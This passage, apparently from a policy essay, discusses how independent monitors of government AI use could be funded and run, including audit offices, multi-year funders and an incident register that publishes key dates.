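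The work also needs money that neither AI companies nor the agencies under review can withdraw. Freedom on the Net, for example, lost its funding in the American freeze on foreign aid in 2025, according to Freedom House (2025). The 2026 edition paused coverage of 34 of its 72 countries and included an appeal for donations. It gives no reason for the pause, but the lost funding is the most likely one. The pause also makes trends harder to follow, because someone must recalculate the earlier average for the remaining 38 countries before comparing it with the new one.

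Grants for AI indices exist, but they are small and tied to single projects. The Future of Life Institute's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2025) announces $157,565 for an index of how AI helps governments concentrate power. That may pay for building an index, but it won't cover ten years of updates. The institute also campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, so people would suspect a monitor that relied on it alone of favoring those limits, the opposite of the bias they would suspect in one that relied on Google or Meta.

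National audit offices could collect much of the data, since many already have a regular budget and the legal right to inspect agencies' records. But a government can cut that budget or leave the top post vacant. It would be safer for the audit office to collect the figures and a university in another country to publish them, with several funders committed for at least five years. The office should release the data on fixed dates, so that readers can treat a missing table as a warning.

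The Australian review also recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses promptly. Such protections would encourage reporting, but if they kept the reports entirely secret, nobody outside government could calculate the delays. The register therefore needs one more rule for company incidents. It could withhold technical details and still publish three dates for each incident: when it began, when the affected body learned of it and when someone verified the fix.
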